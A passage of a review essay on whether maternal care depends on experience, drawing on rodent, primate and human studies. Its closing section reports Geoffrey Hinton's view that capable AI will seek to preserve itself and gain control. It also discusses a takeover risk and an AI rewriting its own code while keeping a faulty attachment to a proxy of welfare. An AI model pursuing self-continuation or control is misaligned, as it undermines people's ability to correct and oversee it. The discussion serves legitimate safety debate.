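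This circuit matures early. In a preprint that Jamieson and Kohl cite, young laboratory mice abruptly began to care for pups between their 14th and 15th days of life, regardless of earlier social experience and without needing ovarian hormones. At the same age, immune cells in the brain pruned connections onto the galanin cells, which then began to respond to pups.

The finding fits poorly with the claim that juvenile care evolved as practice, because short-lived animals whose mothers don't need to learn should not need practice. The juveniles may be helping younger siblings, or the caregiving circuit may mature long before it is needed, as the by-product hypothesis suggests. Juvenile male mice also care for pups, and the sexes diverge only at puberty, when males become aggressive. The bonobos in Ohio followed a similar course.

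### Days spent with pups

A virgin adult rat avoids pups at first, but in 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that she begins to care for them if she lives with them long enough. The experimenter puts foster pups in her cage and swaps them for fresh ones every day, because the rat has no milk. Care typically begins after 6 to 8 days, with a range of 2 to 11, according to *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* (2025). She retrieves the pups, licks them and even crouches over them in the nursing posture.

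Researchers call this change sensitisation. It also occurs in rats without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it doesn't depend on the hormones those glands make. Pregnancy and about a week of contact with pups lead to similar behaviour, but pregnancy makes the mother ready to care for her pups when they arrive.

Much of the change during that week seems to be a decline in fear. Jamieson and Kohl report that as mice spend time with pups, the pathways that make pups unpleasant weaken and the reward system becomes more active. Some of Harlow's motherless monkeys may have got used to infants in a similar way through their own first infant, but giving birth can't explain the change in virgin rats.

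Young rats become caregivers much more readily than adults. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, which reviews the rodent literature, reports that sensitisation takes one day in 20-day-old females and seven days in adult males. This difference would suit an animal that needs to practise care early, but it could equally mean that the fear of pups develops only later.

Contact with pups doesn't always make virgin rats maternal. The virgins in the 2025 experiment had lived with pups since the pups' birth, but eight or nine days later they still showed no maternal behaviour, and only the mothers retrieved pups. The classic procedure keeps supplying a virgin with new, very young pups until she responds. Living near a growing litter that is in its mother's care may be a much weaker stimulus.

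Mice are quicker than rats. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, ten virgins took an average of 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third, by which time they were nearly as fast as mothers had been on the first day (67 seconds).

The improvement seems to come partly from reward. Jamieson and Kohl describe recordings from dopamine cells, which signal reward, in virgin mice exposed to pups. The cells fired most when a mouse made contact with a pup, and responded less as she became more efficient at retrieving pups. When researchers briefly silenced the cells at the moment of contact, the mice retrieved less well in later tests. This is good evidence that a mouse learns from her own caregiving, because the researchers interfered only with her brain's response to her own contact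 with pups.

Experience with pups can also make care harder to disrupt. Virgin female mice deprived of food may neglect or attack pups, because cells that signal hunger inhibit the cells that promote care. Food deprivation does not make virgins attack once they have spent several days with pups, a difference that would not appear in tests on well-fed animals.

*Killing behaviors in rodents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in male gerbils that had stopped killing pups while living with a pregnant mate. When researchers removed the mate for one to three days, half of the males that had not yet lived with a litter began killing again, while none of those that had already reared a litter did. The difference is large, though rearing pups may not fully explain it, because the fathers were probably older and had lived with their mates for longer.

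### Learning by watching

Virgin mice learn to retrieve pups faster when a mother is present. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, filmed 14 virgins that shared a cage with a mother and her litter for several days. They began to retrieve pups reliably on the second day, earlier than ten virgins that lived with pups but no mother. The team required only two successes in ten trials to count retrieval as reliable. The pups without a mother went unfed for up to 12 hours at a time, so they may have behaved differently.

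The films showed that when a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back to it, in effect making her spend time with the pups. Carcea and colleagues called this shepherding and counted hundreds of cases. Mothers rarely did it when there were no pups in the cage. Virgins that were shepherded more on the first day retrieved more pups at the end of that day (r = 0.75).

The team separated the effects of watching from those of contact by placing other virgins in an arena while a mother retrieved ten pups a day for four days. Some virgins shared the open space with her, some were behind a clear barrier and some were behind an opaque one. About half an hour after each session, each virgin had ten trials, with two minutes to retrieve a pup in each. The next table shows how many virgins retrieved at least one pup over the four days, including those whose brains the team had altered.

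| What the virgin experienced | Virgins that retrieved |
|---|---|
| Mother retrieving, no barrier | 11 of 15 |
| Mother retrieving, clear barrier | 12 of 19 |
| Mother retrieving, opaque barrier | 2 of 18 |
| Clear barrier, virgin born without oxytocin receptors | 3 of 10 |
| Clear barrier, salt water in the left auditory cortex | 7 of 9 |
| Clear barrier, oxytocin blocker in the left auditory cortex | 2 of 10 |
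| Opaque barrier, pathway from a visual area switched on | 4 of 5 |
| Opaque barrier, same surgery but no effective stimulation | 1 of 6 |

The comparison between the clear and opaque barriers is convincing. Every virgin met pups in her own trials, so meeting pups can't explain the difference, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand experiments. The evidence from virgins without oxytocin receptors is weaker. Only 3 of 10 learned, compared with 12 of 19 ordinary virgins, but this difference is not significant (P = 0.13). The blocker is better evidence for oxytocin's role because it acted only in the left auditory cortex and only in adulthood.

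Carcea and colleagues did not assign mice to groups at random, although the people scoring the behaviour didn't know which group each mouse was in. The lack of random assignment matters less than it would for monkeys, because mice of an inbred strain are almost genetically identical and so have fewer natural differences that could distort the result. Differences between litters or batches could still distort it.

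The two-minute limit may also make virgins look less able than they are. About 5% of Carcea's virgins retrieved or mauled a pup before the experiment and were excluded, whereas Wu and colleagues describe virgin female mice as caring for pups spontaneously. The tests could explain part of this disagreement. If an inexperienced female needs several minutes to gather a litter, a short trial in an unfamiliar arena will often end before she starts.

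### How oxytocin changes what a mouse hears

Mothers find stray pups by their ultrasonic distress calls. *Oxytocin Enables Maternal Behavior by Balancing Cortical Inhibition* (Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, 2015) explains how a female's brain becomes sensitive to these calls. Together with Carcea's experiments, its findings suggest the following sequence.

1. A virgin sees a mother retrieve a pup, or the mother chases her into the nest. Oxytocin cells in her hypothalamus become active. For the sight of a retrieval, the signal probably comes from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain.
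2. These cells send oxytocin to her left auditory cortex, often while a pup is calling.
3. At first, a call excites and inhibits the cells of her auditory cortex about as strongly as it does in a mother, but the two signals don't match in timing or from one call to the next. As a result, the cells fire weakly and unpredictably.
4. When calls and oxytocin arrive together, the connections adjust until inhibition closely follows excitation. The cells then fire at precise moments in the call.
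5. The call now stands out from other sounds, and the female is more likely to go to the pup.

Recordings support the third and fourth steps. Marlin and colleagues measured how well excitation and inhibition matched across calls, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The typical value was 0.67 in mothers, −0.13 in inexperienced virgins and 0.62 in virgins that had lived with a mother and pups. Responses to pure tones did not differ between the groups, so experience had not simply improved the females' hearing.

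The team then tested whether oxytocin causes the change in behaviour. Within 12 hours of moving in with a mother and litter, 20 of 36 virgins injected with oxytocin had retrieved a pup, compared with 6 of 27 injected with salt water. Among virgins that lived alone and met pups only during tests, 9 of 19 given oxytocin had retrieved a pup after six days, compared with 2 of 16 without it. So oxytocin speeds up learning, but about half of the isolated females given it still hadn't learned.

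The left auditory cortex still matters after learning. Temporarily silencing it in experienced females lowered their success rate from 97% to 49%. Silencing the right side lowered it only from 100% to 88%, though that test used just five animals.

Once a female has learned to retrieve pups, she seems to need oxytocin much less. Marlin and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in 11 experienced females, and all of them still retrieved pups. Their success rates fell by 13 to 16 percentage points, which was not significant in such small groups. Carcea and colleagues found that silencing oxytocin cells delayed learning but had little effect once females had learned. Jamieson and Kohl report that mice born without oxytocin are slow to begin caring for pups but nearly normal afterwards.

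These experiments provide much stronger evidence about oxytocin than the urine samples from young bonobos, because the researchers changed the hormone's action and observed the effect on behaviour. However, the experiments don't show that handling an infant raises oxytocin in a juvenile primate.

It is less clear that the watching mice learn how to retrieve. Virgins given oxytocin sometimes retrieved within hours, and an untrained male can groom a pup as soon as the right cells are active, so mice may already have much of the skill. Jamieson and Kohl cite a preprint in which even videos of adult mice showing no parental behavior made viewers more likely to care for pups. If that result holds up, watching may arouse the observer and make her readier to approach pups, rather than show her what to do. The isolated rhesus females who had watched mothers fit this reading well, since they accepted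 their firstborns but held them badly.

### The effects of a mother's care

Mother rats differ in how much they lick and groom their pups. Pups that receive a lot of licking grow into calmer adults. *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* summarises two ways of showing that the licking causes this. Pups of low-licking mothers do better if high-licking mothers raise them, or if an experimenter strokes them daily with a paintbrush.

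Francis and colleagues showed in 1999 that the effect extends to the next generation. Daughters of low-licking rats, raised by high-licking foster mothers, licked their own pups a lot. The result is consistent with Maestripieri's finding that rhesus females pass on infant abuse through experience, not genes.

However, fostering can itself change how a mother behaves. In *Foster Dams Rear Fighters*, mouse mothers took longer to retrieve foster pups than their own and licked them less. A fair test therefore has to foster every pup, including some to mothers of the same type (high or low licking) as their birth mothers. Otherwise, an effect of fostering could be mistaken for an effect of licking.

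In 2001 Gonzalez and colleagues raised female rats without mothers, keeping the pups in cups and feeding them milk through a tube. As adults, these females licked their own pups and crouched over them less than mother-reared females did. Extra stroking in infancy partly restored this behaviour.

Less than four minutes of stroking a day is enough to prevent some of the nerve damage seen in rat pups that grow up without their mother. *Physiological changes of growth hormone during lactation in pup rats artificially reared* describes a routine of 45 seconds with a paintbrush, five times a day. The researchers don't claim that this reproduces a mother's care. They also gave the pups wood chips from a mother's cage and kept them in a room with other litters, so the pups could smell and hear a nest.

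The repair was only partial, presumably because stroking replaces licking but not the warmth or the contact with littermates that a pup raised in a cup also lacks. These rats still cared for their pups, unlike many of Harlow's isolated monkeys.

Less drastic changes to early life can also affect later care. Mice whose mothers had too little nesting material later spent less time in the arched posture that lets pups suckle easily, according to *Maternal care of heterozygous dopamine receptor D4 knockout mice*. In prairie voles, a species in which fathers help raise the young, *Dynamic duos* (2025) reports that offspring raised by a single mother are less likely to care for other voles' pups. Most of these effects concern how much care an animal gives, so they are little evidence of whether the care is clumsy.

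### Practising on younger siblings

The closest rodent test of the learning-to-mother hypothesis used prairie voles, whose juveniles often stay at home and care for the next litter. In *Alloparenting experience affects future parental behavior and reproductive success in prairie voles* (2010), Stone and colleagues let juveniles care for one litter of siblings, two litters or none. They later paired these voles in seven combinations and recorded how each pair treated its own pups.

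The results were mixed.

- When neither parent had practised, the mother spent more time in the nest with her pups.
- Fathers who had cared for one litter licked their pups more than fathers who had cared for none, but also more than fathers who had cared for two.
- Pups with at least one practised parent gained weight faster, but only at certain stages of development.

Faster growth is the most persuasive benefit because it measures how the pups fared. The licking result is harder to explain as an effect of practice, since a second litter should not make a father lose what he learned from the first. With seven kinds of pair and many measures, a few differences will also occur by chance. The extra time inexperienced mothers spent in the nest could mean that they were less efficient or were making up for their inexperience, as some first-time monkey mothers seem to do.

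Voles without practice still raised their pups, whereas among the tamarins every infant of an inexperienced mother died. Voles with practice may have raised slightly better-fed pups. Salo and French had reported in 1989 that Mongolian gerbils benefited from growing up with younger siblings.

Staying at home can make a bigger difference to whether a vole cares for pups at all. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* notes that juvenile females do so readily, but that inexperienced adult females often neglect or even kill pups unless they have lived with their parents until adulthood. Practice could explain this, but, as with the tamarins, a daughter who stays at home also has more time with her parents and more chances to watch them.

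In *Adolescent prairie voles practice parenting*, Finton and colleagues tested why adolescent voles care for pups. They reasoned that adolescents would care for siblings if they helped in order to spread shared genes, but for any available pups if they needed practice. They concluded that the voles were practising. But a general parental instinct to respond to every pup would produce the same behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence against kin selection than for practice. The team also found that the hormones behind adolescent care differ from those behind adult parenting. This suggests that adolescent care is not just adult care appearing early, which makes a simple by-product explanation somewhat less likely.

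### Which parts of rodent care need experience

| Part of care | Without the experience | With the experience |
|---|---|---|
| A mother's retrieving, licking, crouching and nest-building | Present at the first birth | Begins sooner after later births |
| Care by an adult virgin rat | Avoids pups | Usually begins after about a week with pups |
| Retrieval by a virgin mouse | Slow or absent | Close to a mother's after a few days with pups |
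| Response of the auditory cortex to pup calls | Weak and unpredictable in virgins | Like a mother's after living with a mother and litter |
| Resistance to hunger in virgin mice | May attack pups | Food deprivation no longer causes attacks |
| Amount of licking by a mother rat | Reduced if she had no mother | Partly restored by stroking in infancy |
| Growth of a vole's own pups | Adequate | Faster at some stages if a parent cared for siblings |

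Almost all maternal behaviour appears at least partly without experience. The clearest exception is virgin adult rats, which need either hormones or days with pups before they will care for them. In mice, experience mostly speeds up behaviour they can already produce. It also affects how much care a mother gives and how easily hunger or the loss of a mate disrupts care.

Most of these effects look more like changes in motivation and recognition than in skill. This weakens the rodent evidence for the learning-to-mother hypothesis, which is mainly about skill. The experiments do support the related idea that contact with infants makes an animal readier to care for them.

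### From rodents to primates

Rodents and primates probably share some of the mechanisms behind caregiving. Damage to the medial preoptic area abolishes or severely impairs maternal behaviour in rats, mice and sheep, and also in marmosets, which are primates. Virgin rats and isolated monkeys both fear unfamiliar infants, and spending time with infants seems to reduce this fear.

The skills needed to handle infants are much less similar between rodents and primates. A mouse can carry a pup in her mouth almost any way up, but a monkey or chimpanzee has to hold her infant in the right position. Barbara the chimpanzee never picked up her first newborn, even though she had been through pregnancy and birth, which are normally enough to produce the right movements in a mouse. A rodent experiment in which practice adds no skill is therefore weak evidence about whether a chimpanzee needs to practise.

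Rodents also rely more on smell than monkeys do. Male mice in Wu's laboratory stopped attacking pups when the team disabled their vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals. Monkeys such as macaques and vervets have no working version of that organ. The part of the brain that holds back care in a virgin mouse may therefore have no close equivalent in a juvenile vervet, who is usually eager to hold an infant from the start.

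Findings do not always generalize even between rats and mice. *Wired for motherhood* found that in their first test, virgin mice housed with a mother from the day she gave birth retrieved pups as quickly as she did, while virgin rats can take a week to begin. Laboratory mice also live in small cages with plenty of food, so experiments on them could miss a benefit of practice just as easily as studies of well-fed monkey colonies.

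## Evidence from people: child caretakers, institutional upbringing and trials

A human newborn can't cling to its mother or hold up its head, so a first-time mother has more to learn than a mouse or a macaque does. In many societies, girls spend years learning to look after infants before they have their own. But researchers can't raise girls in isolation, as Harlow raised monkeys, or randomly assign them younger siblings. Most human studies therefore compare people whose lives already differed, and the few randomised trials mostly measured outcomes other than caregiving skill.

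### How much care children give

*Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* (Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues, 2022) pooled 85,597 observations of 690 children and adolescents in twelve societies that live at least partly by hunting and gathering. Girls were looking after younger children in 4% of observations and boys in 1%.

Four per cent of a twelve-hour day is 29 minutes. At that rate, a girl would do over 2,600 hours of childcare between the ages of three and eighteen, while a boy at 1% would do about 650. The amount also varied widely between societies. Among children aged about seven to twelve, childcare took up between 1% and 10% of observations, or from seven minutes to over an hour a day.

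Children's contribution to childcare looks much larger when researchers measure it from the infant's perspective. The figures in this table, except those in the first row, come from *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, which compares childcare in hunter-gatherer and industrial societies.

| People | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve foraging societies | Share of a child's time spent on childcare | Girls 4%, boys 1% |
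| Hadza of Tanzania | Share of daytime minutes in a baby's first year that involved siblings | Older sisters 18%, older brothers 9% |
| Agta of the Philippines and BaYaka of the Congo | Share of care that came from young people who were not yet adults | About 54% |
| US families with both a teenager and a younger child | Families in which teenagers regularly helped with childcare | 20% |

The two ways of counting are compatible because several children share each infant. Six girls who each spend 4% of the day with the same baby, at different times, cover 24% of its day. Children in hunter-gatherer camps usually mind younger ones in mixed-age playgroups, so the work is light for each child and they can keep playing.

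American teenagers rarely get this kind of practice. In the US survey, a teenager regularly helped with childcare in about 4% of households with children. Lack of opportunity is probably part of the reason. Only 22% of those households had both a teenager and a child under twelve, and when the Covid-19 pandemic kept British families at home, mothers with older children in the house got more help from those children than from fathers, grandparents or anyone else.

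Lew-Levy and colleagues also found that children did less childcare where dangerous animals were common or good water was hard to get. A girl's surroundings therefore affect how much practice she gets, regardless of how much she needs.

### Whether minding siblings prepares a girl for motherhood

There is reasonable evidence that daughters who look after infants help their mothers. *Comes the Child before Man* (Hrdy 2004) describes research on the Truk islands in Micronesia, where women whose first child was a daughter had higher reproductive success than women whose first two children were sons. In a farming population in the Gambia, children with older sisters survived better than those without.

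The Truk comparison is the more convincing of the two because the sex of a first child is close to random, so the two groups of mothers should have been alike in other ways. In a third study, from a village in Trinidad, nine mothers with helpers at home, usually daughters, had higher reproductive success than 29 mothers without. This evidence is weaker because a woman with many children is also more likely to have a daughter old enough to help.

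These findings support kin selection. Hrdy also lists practice as a possible benefit to helpers, but none of these studies followed the girls to their own first births.

Researchers could use birth order to fill this gap. A youngest daughter has no younger siblings to mind, but she has the same parents as her older sisters and grew up in a similar home, so researchers could compare her first infant with their first infants. The comparison would work better where households live far apart than in a foraging camp, where a youngest daughter can mind her cousins. It would still have to allow for other effects of birth order, such as how well parents could feed each child.

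### Luo boys who did girls' work

In 1968, the anthropologist Carol Ember studied child caretakers in Oyugis, a Luo community in western Kenya. Her study is the closest to an experiment on this subject because, by chance, unusually many households had no daughter of the right age to mind a baby. In these households, sons minded the baby and did other housework that usually fell to girls. Ember compared these boys with matched boys who did little of this work, and with girls.

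Whiting and Edwards (1973) summarise Ember's results in *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Sex Differences in the Behavior of Children*. Boys who did a lot of childcare and housework behaved more like girls. They were less aggressive, sought less help and attention, and ordered others about less for their own ends, but were more likely to tell others to behave for the good of the group. Ember observed the children when they were not working, so the differences extended beyond the work itself.

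However, she did not find the difference she had predicted in nurturance (offering others help and comfort), which was her closest measure of motivation to care. Minding infants may have made the boys more responsible and less aggressive without making them more caring.

The positive results are also uncertain. Which families lacked a daughter was a matter of chance, but parents could still assign the work to an obedient son rather than an unruly one. The boys did both childcare and housework, so Ember could not isolate the effect of caring for infants. Chores that took boys away from home, such as fetching water and wood, made little difference. This suggests that hard work alone did not produce the results, though time at home with adult women might have.

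Ember's statistical test also looked for a trend across all three groups. Suppose that boys who didn't do much girls' work scored 10 for aggression, boys who did a lot of it scored 9, and girls scored 4. The trend would be strong, but nearly all of it would come from the ordinary difference between girls and boys.

Whiting and Edwards analysed observations of 134 children in six communities, from Okinawa to New England. At ages three to six, girls and boys didn't differ significantly in how often they offered help or support. By ages seven to eleven, girls offered both more often and also looked after infants more. In Nyansongo, a Kenyan farming community where half the boys aged five and over minded infants, the younger boys were more nurturant than the younger girls. The New England girls, who did little infant care, offered less help and support than girls in the other five communities.

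This pattern fits the idea that children become more caring by giving care, but the time they spend with infants could explain it more simply. Whiting and Edwards found that children everywhere treat infants differently from peers, mostly offering infants help, support and friendly contact. A child who spends more time with infants will therefore score higher for nurturance even if her disposition hasn't changed.

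For example, suppose every child offers help in 30% of interactions with infants and 10% of interactions with others. A girl who has 40% of her interactions with infants would score

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

A boy who has only 10% of his interactions with infants would score

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

The girl would seem 50% more nurturant than the boy, even though they respond to infants in exactly the same way. This might also explain why Ember did not find the expected difference, since she watched the boys when they were off duty.

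### Why girls get the babies

Counts of who does childcare are even weaker evidence about motivation in people than in other primates, because parents tell girls to mind the baby, whereas young bonobos pick up infants without being told to.

Whiting and Edwards argue that parents give girls this work to prepare them for their expected role as women. They think the work explains much of the difference in behaviour between girls and boys, and they warn biologists not to underestimate such training. They also treat the lack of a sex difference in nurturance at ages three to six as evidence against an innate cause. That argument is weaker, because an innate difference can appear late. In the Ohio bonobos, the sexes diverged only in adolescence.

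Maestripieri and Roney think that girls' interest in infants is an adaptation for learning maternal skills. They base this partly on comparison with other primates. If young females in other species have a similar interest in infants, modern human culture is unlikely to have created it in girls. This is a good argument against a purely cultural explanation, but it doesn't show that the interest is an adaptation, because a by-product could also be common to many primates.

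The data from foraging societies don't settle the question. In Lew-Levy and colleagues' model, a young boy's odds of being seen at childcare, rather than at something other than work or play, were about 31% of a girl's. By adolescence they had fallen to about 9%. The gap could widen because girls approaching motherhood have reason to keep practising, or because their parents have more reason to train them for adult work. The team found that girls' and boys' activities differed more where men contributed more of the food, which suggests that children's work partly follows the adult division of labour.

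The work also takes time away from girls' schooling and play. The Harvard economist Marcella Alsan and her colleagues analyzed data on more than 120,000 adolescents in 38 low- and middle-income countries (KALW, 2020). In weeks when a younger sibling was ill, older girls appeared more likely than older boys to miss school.

Any future follow-up of child caretakers should account for how children who do a lot of caretaking differ from those who do little. Among monkeys, juveniles that are keen to handle infants may be healthier or more sociable than others, which would make practice look more useful than it is. Girls who mind many siblings are more likely to come from large or poor families and to miss school, which could make their practice look useless or even harmful.

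### Are inexperienced mothers more likely to struggle?

*Lonely, stressed-out moms* proposes that many mothers in industrial societies struggle after a birth partly because they have had little practice with infants. Depression, anxiety and related disorders around childbirth affect up to an estimated 17.7% of mothers. The review found no study that directly linked these disorders to how much childcare a woman had done before, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

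The review argues that minding infants gives a girl confidence and realistic expectations, and that both protect her when she becomes a mother. There is substantial evidence that confident mothers are less often depressed, especially after a first birth. But depression also makes people doubt their abilities, so it could be lowering the mothers' confidence. The review describes the link from earlier childcare to confidence as only probable.

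Even if both links were real and causal, the total effect could be small. Suppose that experience correlates with confidence at 0.3, that confidence correlates with depression at −0.4, and that experience works only through confidence. The correlation between experience and depression would be

0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12

Differences in experience would then explain about 1.4% of the variation in depression.

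Comparisons between countries don't favour the hypothesis either. Estimated rates range from 3% in Singapore to 38% in Chile, yet most girls in Singapore don't raise infants. The review also notes that countries with high fertility may have higher rates, although girls in large families should get the most practice. It cites only one study of mood around childbirth among hunter-gatherers. Hadza women in that study reported high rates of unhappiness, pain and anxiety, but the sample was small and the discussion mostly concerned physical pain.

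Hunter-gatherer mothers also have more relatives nearby and longer gaps between births than most mothers in industrial societies, so these advantages could explain any difference in mood. Help may matter most to a mother who lacks experience. Hrdy cites a study of unmarried, low-income American teenagers whose children did better on cognitive tests at age four if a grandmother was present.

### Women who grew up in institutions

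The best-known evidence on whether people need to have been cared for to parent well comes from London. Quinton, Rutter and Liddle (1984), in *Institutional rearing, parenting difficulties and marital support*, followed 94 girls who had entered children's homes because their parents could not cope, and 51 girls from the general population. Researchers had first studied both groups in the mid-1960s. The team interviewed the women at ages 21 to 27 and watched those with young children at home.

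In their book *Parenting Breakdown* (1988), Quinton and Rutter rated 40% of the mothers from institutions as poor parents, against 11% of the comparison mothers. They rated 31% and 48%, respectively, as good parents. The 11% is at most six women, so the true size of the gap is uncertain, but it is clearly large. Equally important, most mothers from institutions were not rated as poor parents.

Tracing parenting problems back to their origins can make a bad childhood look much more decisive than it is. Quinton (1984), in *Adverse childhood experiences and the psychosocial functioning of women in early adulthood*, also interviewed 48 London mothers whose children had repeatedly gone into care. He found that the great majority of families with marked parenting problems came from very adverse childhoods, but when he looked forward from childhood, only a minority of those who had suffered such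 adversity developed these problems.

Both can easily be true. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 mothers, 100 had very hard childhoods. If 20 of those 100 and 5 of the other 900 have serious trouble as parents, then 80% of the 25 mothers with serious trouble had hard childhoods, but only 20% of the mothers with hard childhoods have serious trouble.

Quinton and colleagues found that good living conditions and a supportive partner without serious problems of his own strongly protected the women. This makes it unlikely that a poor upbringing fixes how a woman will parent. Quinton concluded that the links between upbringing and parenting were mostly indirect, with each bad circumstance making the next more likely. For instance, a woman who leaves care early with nowhere to go may settle for a violent partner and then have to raise a child without help.

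Selection may explain part of the partner's apparent effect. A woman who was already coping well would find it easier to attract and keep a good partner, and would probably have been a better mother anyway. Researchers can't randomly assign partners, so they can only measure how well the women were coping beforehand and adjust for it.

The study also can't isolate the effect of being cared for. The girls had parents whose care had broken down, and they may have inherited some of their parents' vulnerabilities. The study couldn't separate inheritance from upbringing by swapping infants at birth, as Maestripieri did with macaques. The girls had also seen less of ordinary family life, so they had less chance to watch parents raise children, as well as less parental care themselves. Unlike Harlow's isolated monkeys, however, they had companions and adults around them.

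Researchers at UCL (2026) found a similar link in a later generation, using the UK Millennium Cohort Study of people born around 2000. Children whose mothers had been in care had more behavioural and mental health problems. These outcomes measure a mother's skill less directly than Quinton's home observations, because poverty, school and genes also affect how a child behaves.

### Fathers who do most of the care

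Researchers can study fathers to examine caregiving practice in adulthood without the effects of pregnancy. In 2014 Abraham and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 first-time parents while they watched videos of their own infants. The parents were 20 mothers who did most of the childcare, 21 fathers whose wives did most of it, and 48 gay fathers raising infants without a mother.

The amygdala, which helps register emotionally important things, responded more strongly in mothers than in fathers who were secondary carers. In fathers who were primary carers, it responded about as strongly as in mothers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had a stronger connection between the amygdala and a region that helps people read others' behaviour.

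This suggests that caring for an infant can change a man's brain, but the team scanned each parent only after the baby arrived. Gay couples usually go to great trouble to have a child, so these fathers may have been unusually motivated from the start. Men who respond strongly to infants may also choose to spend more time with them.

Later researchers scanned men before and after they became fathers. In 2023 Martínez-García and colleagues reported small reductions in cortical volume in 40 first-time fathers from Spain and California, but not in childless men. In a follow-up of the Californian fathers published in 2024, Saxbe and Martínez-García found larger reductions in men who spent more time with their infants. Those men also slept worse and had more symptoms of depression. The change may therefore reflect exhaustion as well as learning.

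A randomised trial by Riem and colleagues (2021) avoids most of these problems. They gave some first-time fathers a soft baby carrier to wear and others a baby seat. After three weeks, the fathers who had used the carrier showed a stronger amygdala response to infant crying. This is the best evidence that close contact with an infant changes how men respond to one. But a stronger response to crying could mean greater concern or just greater alarm, and neither shows that a father knows how to settle the baby.

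### Babies and dolls in the classroom

Schools can give many children experience with infants, which makes large randomised trials possible. Roots of Empathy, a programme that began in Toronto in 1996, brings a local parent and baby into a class about nine times in a school year. The pupils mostly watch the parent care for the baby rather than giving care themselves, and an instructor helps them notice what the baby is feeling and how the parent responds.

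Connolly and colleagues (2018) tested the programme on nearly 1,300 pupils aged eight and nine in Northern Ireland, assigning whole schools at random. Just after the programme ended, teachers rated pupils who had taken part slightly higher for helpful behaviour, by 0.20 standard deviations, and lower for difficult behaviour, by 0.16, though the second difference was not quite significant. With a difference of 0.20, a randomly chosen pupil from the programme would score higher than one from a comparison school about 56% of the time. The team found no lasting benefit over the next three years.

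The teachers knew whether a baby had been visiting their class, so even the early benefit may partly reflect what they hoped to see. A child who shares and takes turns with classmates may still not know how to support a newborn's head. The boys in Ember's study show that behaviour towards people in general and care for infants need not change together.

In Western Australia, Brinkman and colleagues (2016) tested a programme that gave girls aged 13 to 15 an electronic doll to look after for a few days, along with lessons on pregnancy and parenting. The doll cried until the girl fed, burped, rocked or changed it. Health officials hoped the work would discourage girls from having a baby young. The team randomly assigned 57 schools to the programme or to ordinary health education and used medical records to follow 2,834 girls to the age of 20.

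The programme did not prevent pregnancy. By age 20, 17% of the girls who had looked after a doll had been pregnant at least once, compared with 11% of the others. After the team adjusted for differences between the groups, the doll group's risk was 36% higher (95% confidence interval 10% to 67%).

Pregnancy depends on contraception, relationships and access to abortion as well as on wanting a baby, and many teenage pregnancies are unplanned. The result therefore does not show that minding the doll made the girls want a baby or more motivated to care for one, or how well they would do it. The doll recorded how long it cried and whether the girl handled it roughly, so researchers could use these records to see whether girls improve with practice. They would then need to test the girls with real infants, because pressing the right sensor settles the doll but not a real infant.

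The programme seems to have affected who became a mother, so comparing how the two groups treated their own babies would not solve the problem, even though the original assignment was random. The extra mothers in the doll group might have been younger or poorer than the rest, which could explain any difference in care.

Trials with new mothers can measure care more directly. Hrdy describes a programme in which trained nurses visited American women at home during pregnancy and for two years after the birth. In the programme's randomised trial, published by Olds and colleagues in 1986, officials confirmed abuse or neglect in 4% of the visited families headed by poor, unmarried teenagers, compared with 19% of similar families without visits. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07). The nurses combined advice, encouragement and practical help, and the mothers were looking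 after their own infants throughout, so the trial can't show how much of any benefit came from learning to care and how much from having someone to turn to.

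## Proposals for AI systems that learn to care

Mice, monkeys and people all inherit at least some readiness to respond to infants, and experience builds on it. AI systems don't inherit this readiness, so anyone who wants one to care for people has to explain where the disposition would come from. Existing proposals differ considerably on this point.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that companies should give AI models "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any capable AI system that acts on its own will soon try to stay in existence and gain more control. Hinton expects such systems to become much smarter than people, so he thinks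 plans to keep them submissive will fail. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

*The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* (Egan) reports that Hinton admitted at the conference that he didn't know how to do this technically. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he was more specific about how evolution made mothers care. He said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones and rewards encourage her to be kind to it, and that she genuinely cares. Developers would have to produce that care in AI systems themselves.

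Hinton also told Zhao that companies should choose training data more carefully, just as he wouldn't let a child read the diaries of serial killers before the child had a strong moral sense. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that in Toronto in spring 2026, he proposed training AI to develop maternal instincts and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far". So "instinct" in his proposal covers both what designers build in and what a system learns.

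Hinton's picture of a mother fits mice better than monkeys. Pregnancy and birth were not enough to make Harlow's isolated rhesus females or Barbara the chimpanzee good mothers. Maternal care is also less unconditional than Hinton suggests. Some rhesus mothers abuse one infant after another, and a mother's genetic interests only partly coincide with her infant's. Developers would need to make AI care more reliable than the maternal care that evolution produced. Hinton says other AI mothers would restrain a rogue one, but this assumes that most of them turn out well.

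He also argues that a caring AI system could rewrite its own code but wouldn't remove its care, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts. This is plausible, because an agent that cares about people would judge the change by how it affects them. But a faulty version of care could persist for the same reason. One of Livingstone's macaques kept a soft toy when offered her own infant back. Similarly, an AI system attached to a sign of human welfare, such as how happy people say they are, would have just as much reason to preserve that attachment.

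### Replies to Hinton

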